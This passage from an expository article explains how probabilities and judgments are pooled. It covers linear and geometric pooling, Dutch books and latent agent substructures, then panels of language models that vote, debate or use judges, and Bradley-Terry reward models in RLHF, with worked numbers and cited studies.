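A search then shows that the parcel is not in the south depot. If the experts have already pooled their views linearly, the probability of the north depot becomes 0.35/(0.35 + 0.15) = 0.70. If they update first, their probabilities for the north depot are 0.75 and 0.5, which average to 0.625. Geometric pooling gives about 0.634 in either order.

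The statistician Albert Madansky introduced the general requirement in 1964, which he called external Bayesianity. Bayesian updating multiplies the probability of each outcome o by a likelihood ℓ(o), the probability of seeing the new evidence if o is true, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. A pool is externally Bayesian if updating every forecaster's probabilities with the same likelihood and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating.

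Geometric pooling meets this condition because the likelihood ℓ(o) enters the product once for each forecaster, raised to that forecaster's weight. The weights sum to one, so these factors multiply to ℓ(o). As *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) notes, the condition fails if the weights do not sum to one.

That paper also distinguishes external Bayesianity from Dietrich and List's individualwise Bayesianity, which requires that updating one forecaster's probabilities before pooling give the same result as updating the pooled probabilities on the same information. Multiplicative pooling satisfies this condition. If only one forecaster learns something that triples the odds, the pooled odds also triple, whereas geometric pooling with two equal weights raises them only by a factor of √3. But if both forecasters learn the same thing, multiplicative pooling raises the odds ninefold.

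No rule can meet both conditions for all evidence. When two forecasters update one after the other, individualwise Bayesianity requires the pooled odds to be multiplied by nine, while external Bayesianity requires the pooled odds to triple. A group that wants to handle both kinds of evidence correctly must know who received it. This difficulty doesn't show up in the parcel search because ruling out a depot twice has the same effect as ruling it out once. Multiplicative pooling gives 0.75 for the north depot in either order.

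Geometric pooling also has drawbacks. If any forecaster gives an outcome a probability of zero, the pooled probability is zero, whatever the others think. The result also depends on how finely the forecasters divide the outcomes. If the two experts had reported only "north" or "not north", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 for north, their geometric pool would be 0.29 instead of 0.31. Linear pooling gives 0.35 in both cases. A panel that merges outcomes to shorten its report can therefore change the result of a later geometric pool.

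A group that pools geometrically may refuse a bet that all its members favour. For example, a bet might win £3 if the parcel is in the north depot, lose £9 if it is in the east, and win £1 if it is in the south. Both experts expect to gain 20 pence, and so would a group that uses any linear pool. A group that uses the geometric pool would expect to lose about 18 pence.

### Whether the order should matter

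Some researchers regard the order effect as a reason to reject linear pooling. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (Yang, 2024) quotes two such objections. Dietrich complains that linear pooling makes a decision-maker "statically rational, but dynamically irrational", and O'Connor and colleagues warn that such a person can be "Dutch booked", or led into a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

In the parcel example, a bookmaker offers a ticket before the search that pays £1 if the parcel is in the north depot, with a refund if it is in the south. A group that trades at its own linear probabilities will pay 70 pence. If the search of the south depot finds nothing, the experts update and pool again, and the group sells the ticket back for 62.5 pence, losing 7.5 pence. If the parcel is in the south depot, the group gets its money back. The bookmaker can make the loss certain by adding a bet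 at even odds, which the group considers fair because it thinks the south depot has a probability of 0.5. The group wins 3.75 pence if the parcel is elsewhere and loses 3.75 pence if it is in the south, so it loses 3.75 pence overall in both cases.

Yang replies that a group may have a good reason to reach different answers. In his example, Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of no disease outbreak and a 10 per cent chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When an outbreak occurs, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Someone who hears only these updated opinions, and considers Alice and Bob equally credible, should think mild and severe equally likely. But anyone who heard the earlier forecasts knows that Alice thought an outbreak unlikely, and should trust her less.

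Linear pooling makes this adjustment if the group pools before the news arrives. The pooled probabilities are 0.45 for no outbreak, 0.05 for a mild one and 0.5 for a severe one, so after the news a mild outbreak has a probability of only 1/11. The same adjustment occurs in the parcel example, where the first expert gave a probability of 0.8 that the parcel was not at the south depot and the second gave 0.2. Updating the linear pool gives the same result as averaging their updated probabilities with those numbers as weights: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70.

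This suggests a way to remove the order effect while keeping linear pooling. Each expert reports an updated probability and a weight, where the weight has been multiplied by the probability the expert had given to what happened. The reports (0.75, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.2) then combine to 0.70, the same result as pooling first, so the bookmaker's scheme no longer works.

Whether the weights should change in this way depends on what they mean. Koliander and colleagues explain that a linear pool can be read as an average over rival models, weighted by the probability that each is correct. Bayesian updating then requires a model to lose weight if it gave the evidence a low probability. But if the weights represent each region's right to a say in a joint forecast, one surprise is a poor reason to take that right away. One surprise is also weak evidence against an expert, since events with a 10 per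 cent chance should occur one time in ten.

Yang proposes a weaker condition, under which the order must be irrelevant only when the experts already agree on the probability of every outcome that the news rules out. Linear pools are the only rules that satisfy this condition together with a standard axiom of expected-utility theory and two conditions on how the group respects unanimous opinion. The first is that the group prefers one option to another if all the experts do. The second is that the group does not value an option less when every expert comes to value it more. If the order must never matter, only dictatorships meet these two conditions. Geometric pooling avoids that result because it violates the first of these two conditions, as the bet on the parcel shows.

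*Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) gives a related result for groups that learn only about matters on which they already agree. In its example, three people all give a probability of 0.7 to the claim that an ageing population is straining health care and pensions, but they disagree about whether the country needs new immigration policies. If they learn that the first claim is true, the linear pool puts the probability that new policies are needed at about 0.67, whether they pool before or after learning it. The order doesn't matter because they all gave the first claim the same probability, so learning it doesn't change anyone's weight in the pool.

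Gordienko and colleagues prove that this agreement persists from one stage to the next. The three people also agree on the probability that tax revenue is sufficient and on the probability that both claims are true. They therefore still agree on the probability of the second claim after learning the first, and can learn the second too without an order effect. This result helps when a group updates on routine data whose probabilities nobody disputes, but news often matters most when people disagreed about how likely it was.

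External Bayesianity also does not prevent manipulation. Two forecasters who give an event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 have odds of 1 and 4, so their geometric pool has odds of 2, or a probability of 0.67. The second forecaster can raise the pool to 0.8 by reporting 0.94. If there are only two outcomes and an odd number of forecasters, the group can instead use the median, which resists exaggeration here as it did for the economic forecasts. The median is also externally Bayesian in this case, because common evidence shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount.

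This solution fails with three or more outcomes. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (Feys 2026) studies investors who vote on the pricing formula of an automated trading system, and applies the result to pooling. It measures how far a pool is from a forecaster's opinion by comparing the logarithms of their probability ratios. With three or more outcomes, no externally Bayesian pool that is continuous, treats forecasters alike and responds to their opinions can prevent them from gaining by misreporting. The theorem relies on further conditions under which the statistician Christian Genest singled out geometric pooling. Without them, a group could resist this kind of manipulation by taking medians along perpendicular axes in the space of log-ratios, although the result would depend on the choice of axes.

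### Agents composed of agents

The same mathematics can describe agents' goals instead of forecasters' expectations. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. The agent might be a language model or one of several competing tendencies within it. Its welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because language models are trained to assign a high log-probability to the text in their training data.

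A group's distribution is the weighted geometric pool of its members' distributions. A member benefits if its expected welfare is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. The question is whether every member can benefit at once.

With two outcomes, A and B, the answer is no. If an agent gives A a probability of x and the group gives it P, the agent's expected welfare is

P log x + (1 − P) log(1 − x)

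This rises with P if x is above one half and falls if x is below it. An agent that leans towards A benefits only if the group gives A a higher probability than the agent does, and an agent that leans towards B benefits only if the group gives A a lower probability than the agent does. If two agents assign different probabilities to A, the pooled probability lies strictly between them. If both agents lean the same way, the one that leans more strongly loses, and if they lean in opposite directions, both lose. An agent at exactly one half neither gains nor loses, but its partner still loses.

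With three outcomes, agents can gain by giving less probability to the outcomes they disagree about. Suppose one agent gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.83, 0.16 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.83, 0.01 and 0.16. Their equally weighted geometric pool is about 0.91, 0.04 and 0.04. The pool gives more probability to A, which both agents favour, and less in total to B and C, on which they disagree. Each agent's expected welfare rises from about −0.49 to −0.45.

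Linear pooling cannot benefit some members without harming others. An average of different distributions is more spread out than those distributions are on average, which lowers expected log-probability. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to choosing one member at random as dictator, which can be disastrous for the rest. They prove that geometric pooling cannot benefit every member of some groups, whatever positive weights are used, and that splitting an agent into parts nearly identical to it never makes all the parts better off. But if a group's distribution can arise from a pool that benefits every member, so can any distribution close enough to it.

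Their results on recursion also address the earlier problem of grouping. Replacing an agent with several parts leaves the overall pool unchanged if the parts' weights add up to the agent's old weight and the parts, pooled in proportion to those weights, give the agent's distribution. This is the geometric counterpart of reporting "0.3, from two forecasters". If the group instead gives every member an equal weight, an agent can gain influence by presenting itself as two. In the example above, splitting the first agent in two would raise its share of the weight from a half to two-thirds, and the pool would then give B a probability of 0.07 and C a probability of 0.03.

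Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a geometric pool of two different parts, or of any larger number. Even if some parts are fixed in advance, one can usually find others that complete the pool. Being able to write a model's behaviour as a pool of several agents is therefore no evidence that the model contains them. Lee and colleagues say that the parts need not correspond to anything people could interpret or locate inside a network.

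An agent can also gain from joining a group when some or all of its parts lose. Lee and colleagues give the example of a person with desires to eat, sleep and play who joins a group devoted to productive work. The person may benefit while the desire to sleep loses out. In the numerical example, the first agent could be an equal pool of two parts, one that gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.24, 0.75 and 0.01, and another that gives them about 0.985, 0.012 and 0.003. The agent gains from joining the group, but both parts lose. The expected welfare of the part that favours B falls from −0.61 to −1.50, because the group gives B almost no probability. The other part's expected welfare falls from −0.08 to −0.46, because it favours A even more strongly than the group does.

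The relevance of these results to actual interests depends on how welfare is defined. A forecaster who thinks a hurricane is likely does not usually want one, so a high probability does not generally indicate a preference. The definition also counts an agent as better off whenever its favourite outcomes become more certain, even though the agent could have chosen a more certain distribution itself. If an agent's distribution already matches how often it wants each outcome, a shift towards its favourite would not be a gain.

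## Panels of language models that vote, debate and pass answers on

A language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, usually with some randomness in its choice of the next fragment. The same model can therefore answer the same question differently on different runs, and developers often collect several answers and combine them. Each run or model that contributes an answer is called an agent. Most panels of agents follow one of four designs, which differ in what they pass forward:

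| Design | What the next step receives |
|---|---|
| Vote | Each agent's final answer |
| Debate | Every agent's latest answer, usually with its reasoning, which the agents read before answering again |
| Layered mixture of agents | The answers from one layer of models, which the models in the next layer read before writing their own |
| Judge | The other agents' answers or reasoning, from which one model selects a result |

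A layered mixture normally draws on different models, and *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes such systems as ensembles for that reason.

Closure is easy in all four designs because a language model can read another model's answer as readily as a question. But an answer does not mean the same thing in every round. Five matching answers in the first round come from five separate attempts, while after a debate they may come from one attempt that four other agents copied.

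### Votes that share their errors

If nine agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is correct 73 per cent of the time. But language models' errors are rarely independent, because runs of the same model differ only in their random sampling, and different models learn from much of the same text.

A standard formula from survey statistics measures the damage. Suppose each of N agents has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation r. The variance of their average error is

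σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

An independent panel of M agents would have a variance of σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective panel size:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Nine agents with a correlation of r = 0.5 have 9/5, or 1.8, effective votes. Adding more agents can't raise this number above 1/r, which is 2 here.

| Agents | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
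| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Upper limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured these correlations in panels of up to 30 runs of the same model. They tested 13 models that anyone can download, with 3 to 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a single run was right 34.3 per cent of the time on average, and at least one of 30 runs was right 54.4 per cent of the time. But increasing the panel from two runs to 30 raised the accuracy of the vote by only 0.3 percentage points. Across the models and five sets of questions, the correlation between runs averaged 0.78, which makes 30 runs equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones.

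Runs of a single model are correlated because the model tends to get some questions right on almost every run and others wrong on almost every run. As the panel grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, so voting helps on questions where that answer is right and hurts on the rest.

You can't tell from the effective size alone which effect is larger. Imagine two models that answer yes-or-no questions. The first is right 90 per cent of the time on half the questions and 30 per cent of the time on the other half. The second is right 70 per cent of the time on half and 10 per cent on the other half. The correlation between runs is 0.375 for both, so nine runs of either model are worth 2.25 independent ones. But a vote among nine runs lowers the first model's accuracy from 60 per cent to about 55, and raises the second's from 40 per cent to about 45.

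Reducing the correlation is therefore not enough to improve the vote if the new answers are also wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič made one model's choices more random, which lowered the correlation and raised the chance that at least one of 30 runs was right. But the vote did not become more accurate, because the added variety was spread over wrong answers.

Mixed panels did better, but the gain depended on the task. For the question sets, Fortuna and Bertalanič used half the questions to choose the best combination of five models and the other half to test it. The chosen panel had a correlation of 0.37 and an accuracy of 83.2 per cent, far above its average member's 61 per cent but below the 86.8 per cent that its strongest member scored alone.

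On rough numerical estimates, by contrast, a panel of five small models from different developers was more accurate than any of its members. Its estimates were off by an average of 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.80 for its best member. Estimates that are wrong in opposite directions can cancel out, unlike wrong answers to a multiple-choice question. For example, the geometric mean of one estimate ten times too high and another ten times too low is correct. Averaging runs of one model hardly helped with estimates either. About 87 per cent of the squared error came from a bias that the runs shared on each question, which averaging cannot remove.

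The estimation results need some caution, because more than a quarter of the reference answers looked implausible. Every model erred in the same direction on 31.5 per cent of all the questions, but this fell to 19.1 per cent when Fortuna and Bertalanič left out the questions with suspect answers.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors. A panel of highly capable models could therefore be accurate because its members are accurate, but gain little from having several of them.

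### Counting the same answer by several routes

A later round cannot simply add up the effective sizes of the panels that feed into it. If nine agents form three panels of three, and the errors of every pair of agents have a correlation of 0.5, each panel is worth 1.5 independent votes. Adding the three figures gives 4.5, but all nine agents together are worth only 1.8. The sum would be right if errors in different panels were uncorrelated. A central office therefore needs to know how errors are correlated between panels as well as within them.

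The robot used a list of source identities to avoid double counting. A similar list would show that one run had reported to two panels, but it would treat two models with different names as separate sources even if they make many of the same mistakes. Counting them as one source would also be wrong, because they overlap only partly. The formula allows for partial overlap by adjusting how much the agents count, from every agent counting in full when the correlation is zero to the whole panel counting as a single agent when it is one.

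Mistakes can also spread when agents read each other's answers. In a layered mixture with three agents per layer, where every agent reads all the answers from the layer below, a mistake by one first-layer agent reaches all three agents in the second. If they repeat it, whoever reads the second layer sees three agents making the same claim. With a third layer of the same size, the mistake can reach the final reader by nine routes. Keeping the first-layer answers alongside the later ones would at least let that reader check how many agents made the claim before seeing any other agent's answer.

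### Giving better models more weight

A panel can also improve on the simple vote by giving its members unequal weights, and the best weights are known if errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that an agent with accuracy x on questions with K options should have the weight

w = log((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

On yes-or-no questions, this weight is the logarithm of the odds that the agent is right. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.41. One agent of the first kind can outvote five of the second kind, but not six. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so this weighted vote is multiplicative pooling again and overcounts shared evidence in the same way.

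A panel often has no answer key from which to measure accuracy. Ai and colleagues offer two substitutes. One finds the accuracies that best explain how often each pair of models gives each pair of answers. The other combines the answers by a provisional rule, treats the results as an answer key, and scores the models against it. With four models from different developers, among them GPT-4o and Phi-4, both methods gave the same results to two decimal places:

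| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which of two responses is preferred (UltraFeedback) | 72.21% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
| Answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 89.32% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| Predicting who will leave a maternal health programme (ARMMAN) | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

The weighted vote beat the simple vote on all three tasks, though by less than 1.5 percentage points, and lost to the best single model on MMLU. Ai and colleagues reply that nobody can identify the best model without labelled examples. That is a fair defence where labels are unavailable, but many organisations could label a few hundred examples and find out which model is best.

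The weighted vote's gain over the simple vote was larger on MMLU questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. It scored 24.79 per cent on these questions, and the simple vote scored 17.23 per cent. Both scores are low because these are the questions where voting is most likely to fail.

Ai and colleagues also ran all eight of their models together, adding a weaker model from each developer. The weighted vote still beat the simple one, but it was less accurate on every task than with the four strong models alone. On UltraFeedback, for example, its accuracy fell from 73.66 to 72.44 per cent. If errors were independent and the weights correct, extra votes could never reduce expected accuracy, so at least one of those conditions must have failed. When errors are not independent, it is also risky to estimate a model's accuracy from how often it agrees with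 the others. If three of four models share a misconception, they will agree with one another, and the fourth will look unreliable.

### What a debate adds to the first vote

In a debate, each round's answers are the inputs to the next, but this may achieve nothing. If three agents independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. Suppose each agent then adopts one of the three answers at random, possibly its own. The proportion of correct answers stays at 60 per cent on average, because each answer is equally likely to be adopted, whether right or wrong. However, the majority after one round is right only 61.1 per cent of the time. If the agents continue until they all agree, their shared answer is right 60 per cent of the time, so the accuracy gained by voting is lost.

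If each agent instead adopts the majority answer, the panel becomes unanimous after one round and is right 64.8 per cent of the time, the same as the first vote. Debate improves on the vote only if correct answers are more persuasive than incorrect ones.

It is disputed whether debate improves on a vote alone. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites Choi and colleagues' *Debate or Vote* (2025) for the finding that the benefits of debate come largely from the agents' vote rather than their exchange. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) tested this by comparing the majority of three agents' first answers with the majority after a debate, and with the majority after the same number of rounds in which each agent reconsidered alone. Debate improved little on the first vote. It also left the agents unanimous on a wrong answer more often than solitary reconsideration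 did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model, and made their errors more strongly correlated.

That control matters for interpreting the largest gains. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let five runs of a model read one another's answers and revise them twice, average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 34.1 to 61.9 per cent. But the improvement was almost the same with one peer (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6 points). The first-round instructions had asked for an answer before any explanation, so most models had no room to work the problem out until they revised. A single agent that was allowed to write five times as much gained 12.4 points without any peers. Fortuna and Bertalanič had no condition in which agents revised alone, so they could not fully separate the effect of reading peers' answers from the effect of having more room to work.

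They also found that large debates could do worse than small ones. On GSM8K, panels of 30 finished one point below panels of five. They suggest that when several peers share an incorrect intermediate result, the others tend to adopt it. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) reports a related theoretical result from 2024, that agents with the same design or training data can form echo chambers in which a wrong majority prevails.

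*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports the clearest losses, in a study of panels of judges that used 16 small models of at most 14 billion parameters. Each model judged whether a student model's solution was correct, given the question and a reference answer. No debate among three agents did better than its strongest member working alone. A debate among copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04 per cent, 0.77 points below a single copy. A debate among copies of Phi-4-mini lost 0.69 points, and the best debate between different models lost 3.29.

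Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives agents little to examine, so a confidently stated mistake can spread undetected. They tested only one debate procedure, in which agents reflect, criticise and refine. They also note that debate can still help with open-ended work.

In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a panel of models exchanged their reasoning over several rounds. The panel solved 60 per cent of problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, while its best member alone solved 46.7 per cent. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the panel scored 49.5 per cent and the best member 18 per cent. A model that has made a mistake can sometimes recognise a correct derivation that it could not have produced itself. These comparisons do not show how much the best member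 would have improved by working alone for the same number of rounds.

### Judges that read the other agents

A panel can give its answers to a judge instead of counting them, but if there are several judges, their decisions must be combined too. Laddha and colleagues tried all ten possible juries of three from their five best judges, deciding each case by majority vote. The best jury scored 89.61 per cent and the best single judge, Phi-4, scored 89.55 per cent. The difference is about 39 of 64,824 decisions, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The lowest-scoring jury got 88.82 per cent, so someone who picked a jury without testing it could easily have done worse than Phi-4 alone while running three judges instead of one.

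Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, had more success by changing what the judge reads. Their system works in four steps:

1. It divides each agent's solution into short steps.
2. It merges matching steps, so that the solutions form a tree that branches wherever agents diverge.
3. At each branch, the judge reads the steps the agents share and the next few steps on each side, and chooses a side.
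4. The judge follows the chosen branch until it reaches a final answer.

They also trained the judge on examples chosen to stop it from treating the more popular branch as the correct one.

Across four debate and collaboration systems and four sets of questions, this audit was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. A judge that read whole solutions did no better than the vote on average. The audit's advantage over the judge was greatest on questions where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right. On GSM8K, the audit found the right answer in 65 per cent of those cases and the ordinary judge in only 7 per cent.

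Judges also overturn correct majorities. On GSM8K, the audit overturned 2.7 per cent of correct majorities and the ordinary judge 10.4 per cent. At those rates, the audit corrects at least as many answers as it spoils if there is at least one wrong majority with a correct dissenter for every 24 correct majorities. The ordinary judge would need about three such wrong majorities for every two correct ones.

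Auditing helps less when the agents are better, because the majority is wrong less often. When Yang and colleagues used a stronger model, Qwen-7B, the majority vote was already right 92 to 94 per cent of the time on GSM8K, and auditing added only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Auditing also cannot recover the right answer if every agent makes the same mistake.

If the steps of a solution are treated as connected propositions, a panel that voted separately on each step and on the answer could run into the discursive dilemma. The tree avoids this because every complete path through it is one that some agent took, so the audit cannot produce a combination of steps that no agent proposed. But the audit decides the branches in order, and an early mistake can eliminate the correct answer before the judge sees it, much as an early vote bound the roof board. Yang and colleagues' method can keep more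 than one branch to guard against this, and accuracy fell when they removed that option.

Cycles are a further risk when judges compare answers in pairs. Three judges whose rankings match those of Condorcet's three voters produce a cyclic majority, even if each judge is consistent. A single judge can also produce a cycle if it makes each comparison separately. For example, a judge that prefers whichever answer comes first will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if it sees A before B, B before C, and C before A.

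Some models favour an option because of its position. In the health programme task, Ai and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the first of two options 76 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5-3B only 21 per cent, whereas the stronger models from the same two developers stayed close to 50 per cent. The models were making predictions about people rather than comparing answers, but a judge with the same bias would be unreliable. Showing each pair in both orders can reveal the problem. If the judge reverses its preference when the order changes, the system should record a conflict instead of a tie.

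Scoring each answer separately avoids cycles, because numerical scores always form a ranking, but it requires a different skill. Of the judges Laddha and colleagues tested, Phi-4 was the most accurate on correct-or-incorrect verdicts but came ninth at matching the scores, from 1 to 5, that two much larger models gave to conversations. The related Phi-4-Reasoning came first at scoring. A weight based on a judge's performance on one kind of decision may therefore be wrong for another.

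### Why the results differ

Many of the apparent contradictions come from the choice of comparison, since a panel can do much better than its average member and still fall well short of its best one.

| Panel | Compared with | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič's best mixed vote | average member | +22.1 |
| The same vote | strongest member | −3.6 |
| Ai and colleagues' weighted vote, MMLU | majority vote | +1.1 |
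| The same vote | strongest member | −0.7 |
| Yang and colleagues' audit, average | majority vote | +3.2 |
| Laddha and colleagues' best jury | strongest member | +0.1 |
| Laddha and colleagues' best mixed debate | strongest member | −3.3 |
| Ruan and colleagues' debate, AIME | strongest member | +13.3 |

If the user knows which panel member is strongest, comparing the panel with that model is the demanding test. Otherwise, the user can reasonably compare the panel with an average member or a model picked at random.

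The remaining differences depend largely on whether agents can recognise a good answer. They have some chance with a mathematical derivation, where a reader can check each line, and less with a bare verdict or a rough estimate. Fortuna and Bertalanič's debates, for example, greatly changed GSM8K scores but moved the accuracy of numerical estimates by less than one point in either direction.

It also matters how much the agents can reason before they exchange answers. Two of Fortuna and Bertalanič's models worked through each problem before answering, whatever the instructions. They gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from voting among 30 runs, while none of the others gained more than one point. But they gained less from revision than most of the others, because they had already done the reasoning that revision allows. A developer who tests debate on models that must answer immediately may therefore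 see an improvement that disappears once the models can reason first.

Most of these experiments used small models, and none settles how panels of the largest models would behave. Some of the better results for debate come from the tests with commercial models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, combined Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B on professional and scientific questions with ten options. Debate followed by a majority vote was more accurate than either a vote without debate or a single model that reviewed its own answer.

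### When agreement is stable enough to stop

A debate needs a stopping rule, and the obvious one, stopping once a majority agrees, can end the debate on a wrong answer. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents first answer 17, 17 and 13, and the majority answer of 17 is wrong. After reading one another's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13.

Their procedure stops only when enough agents have given the same answer for a set number of consecutive rounds. With three agents and a majority of two, accuracy on GSM8K was 85 per cent when agreement was required in one round and about 98 per cent when it was required in two consecutive rounds. Requiring three or four rounds took longer and did not improve accuracy further. There was a similar threshold for the number of agents who must agree. In a panel of five working on Olympiad problems, accuracy was close to zero if one agent's answer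 was enough to end the debate, and about 43 per cent if three agents had to agree. Requiring four or five did not raise it.

Ruan and colleagues prove that their procedure never replaces an answer with a worse one if an agent's revised answer is always at least as good as the best answer it has read. Their own test shows that this assumption does not always hold. DeepSeek-R1 solved 70 per cent of a set of AIME problems and passed its solutions to a much weaker model, Llama 3.1-8B. Llama's score rose from 3 to 54.4 per cent, still well short of 70, so on many problems it read a correct solution and gave a wrong answer.

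Stability is also weak evidence of correctness when agents copy one another. In the random-copying example, the panel always reaches permanent agreement, but 40 per cent of the time it agrees on a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues found that this happens in practice too. Of the questions on which their three models disagreed at first, 23.9 per cent ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer.

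They therefore look at how confident the agents are, as well as at whether they agree. Each agent reports a probability for every option, and a linear pool combines them. To decide which options to keep, the system uses a method called conformal prediction:

1. Take a set of questions with known answers, and run the same debate on each.
2. For each question, subtract the pooled probability of the right answer from 1. A high score means that the panel gave the right answer little credence.
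3. Find a threshold that about 95 per cent of these scores do not exceed.
4. On a new question, keep every option whose score is within the threshold.

If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it refers them to a person, and if none remains, a person reviews the whole case. Suppose the threshold is 0.88, so that the system keeps any option with a pooled probability of at least 0.12. Three agents favour C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, but give B probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. C would win a vote unanimously. The pooled probabilities are 0.7 for C and 0.2 for B, so the system keeps both and refers them to a person.

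With this setting, the system kept more than one option in 81.9 per cent of the 586 cases that had ended in unanimous error. The debate was no more accurate, but its result now showed that the answer was in doubt, which the vote would not have shown.

The method guarantees that the right answer is among the options kept at least 95 per cent of the time, if the new questions resemble the old ones. When only one option is left, it may be right less often than that. The guarantee also applies only to a round fixed in advance, not to a system that stops as soon as one option is left. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that simpler rules, such as acting only when the highest pooled probability is high enough, caught a similar share of the errors. Those rules lack the guarantee and do not give the person a shortlist.

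### Who chooses the rule

The same reports can lead to different results under different aggregation rules, so whoever sets up a panel has some control over the result. If two agents give A a probability of 0.55 and a third gives it 0.05, a majority vote selects A, but a linear pool gives A a probability of 0.38 and selects the alternative. In Wang and colleagues' system, the operator also decides how often the right answer may be missing from the shortlist, and therefore how many cases go to a person.

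The instructions to a judge can have a similar effect. Laddha and colleagues gave their judges six roles, including lenient, strict and safety-minded. The lenient role reduced Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.79 to 76.59 per cent, apparently because the model began to accept reasonable attempts as correct. Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by only 0.08 points across the six roles when it gave quick verdicts. Whoever writes a weak judge's instructions may therefore be changing the standard that an answer has to meet.

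The choice is less visible when someone asks a model to recommend something for a group. Suppose three friends rate an Italian restaurant 9, 9 and 2 out of ten, and all rate an Indian one 6. The Italian restaurant has the higher total and is the favourite of two friends. The Indian restaurant is better if the aim is to make the least satisfied friend as happy as possible. A user who asks only where the group should eat has not chosen between these aims, but any recommendation will favour one of them. If the model names only the Italian restaurant, the friend who rated it 2 cannot tell from the answer that another reasonable rule would have picked the Indian one.

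## Human preferences turned into a reward for training models

Developers also combine opinions while they are training a language model, and the combined result then affects every answer the model gives. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has four steps:

1. People, called annotators, compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. Developers pool these choices and fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a single score.
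3. They train a language model to write answers with high scores.
4. The language model writes new answers for people to compare, or a model labels the new pairs itself, and the cycle starts again.

Step 2 is the aggregation. Its result is an input to step 3, and the trained model is an input to step 4. If models supply the labels in step 4, the next reward model aggregates opinions that are already aggregates.

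### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) is the score of answer a, the probability that a person prefers a to b is

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 0.41 gives 60 per cent, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable.

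Numerical scores always form a ranking, whatever the annotators chose. This achieves closure by assumption, because the formula cannot represent a cycle and the fit must treat any cycle as error. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that the same limit applies to any scoring formula. If no pair is exactly tied, scores can agree with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

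Suppose three equal groups of annotators have the rankings of Condorcet's three voters, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses this example to show why no set of scores can fit all three majorities. A two-thirds majority requires the winner's score to be higher by log 2, or about 0.69, so the three differences would have to add up to about 2.08. But A's score minus B's, B's minus C's and C's minus A's always add up to zero. Because the three answers are symmetrical, the best fit gives them equal scores.

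An evenly split population also produces equal scores. If half the annotators strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, A wins half the comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent and picked at random.

| Annotators | Actual share preferring A to B | Share implied by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| All indifferent | 50% | 50% |
| Evenly split | 50% | 50% |
| Three groups in a cycle | 67% | 50% |

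In the last two cases, conflicting preferences have been reduced to indifference before the language model's training begins. Any small bias from elsewhere, such as a slight tendency to score longer answers higher, can then determine which answer is favored, just as the newcomer settled the party branch's disputes.

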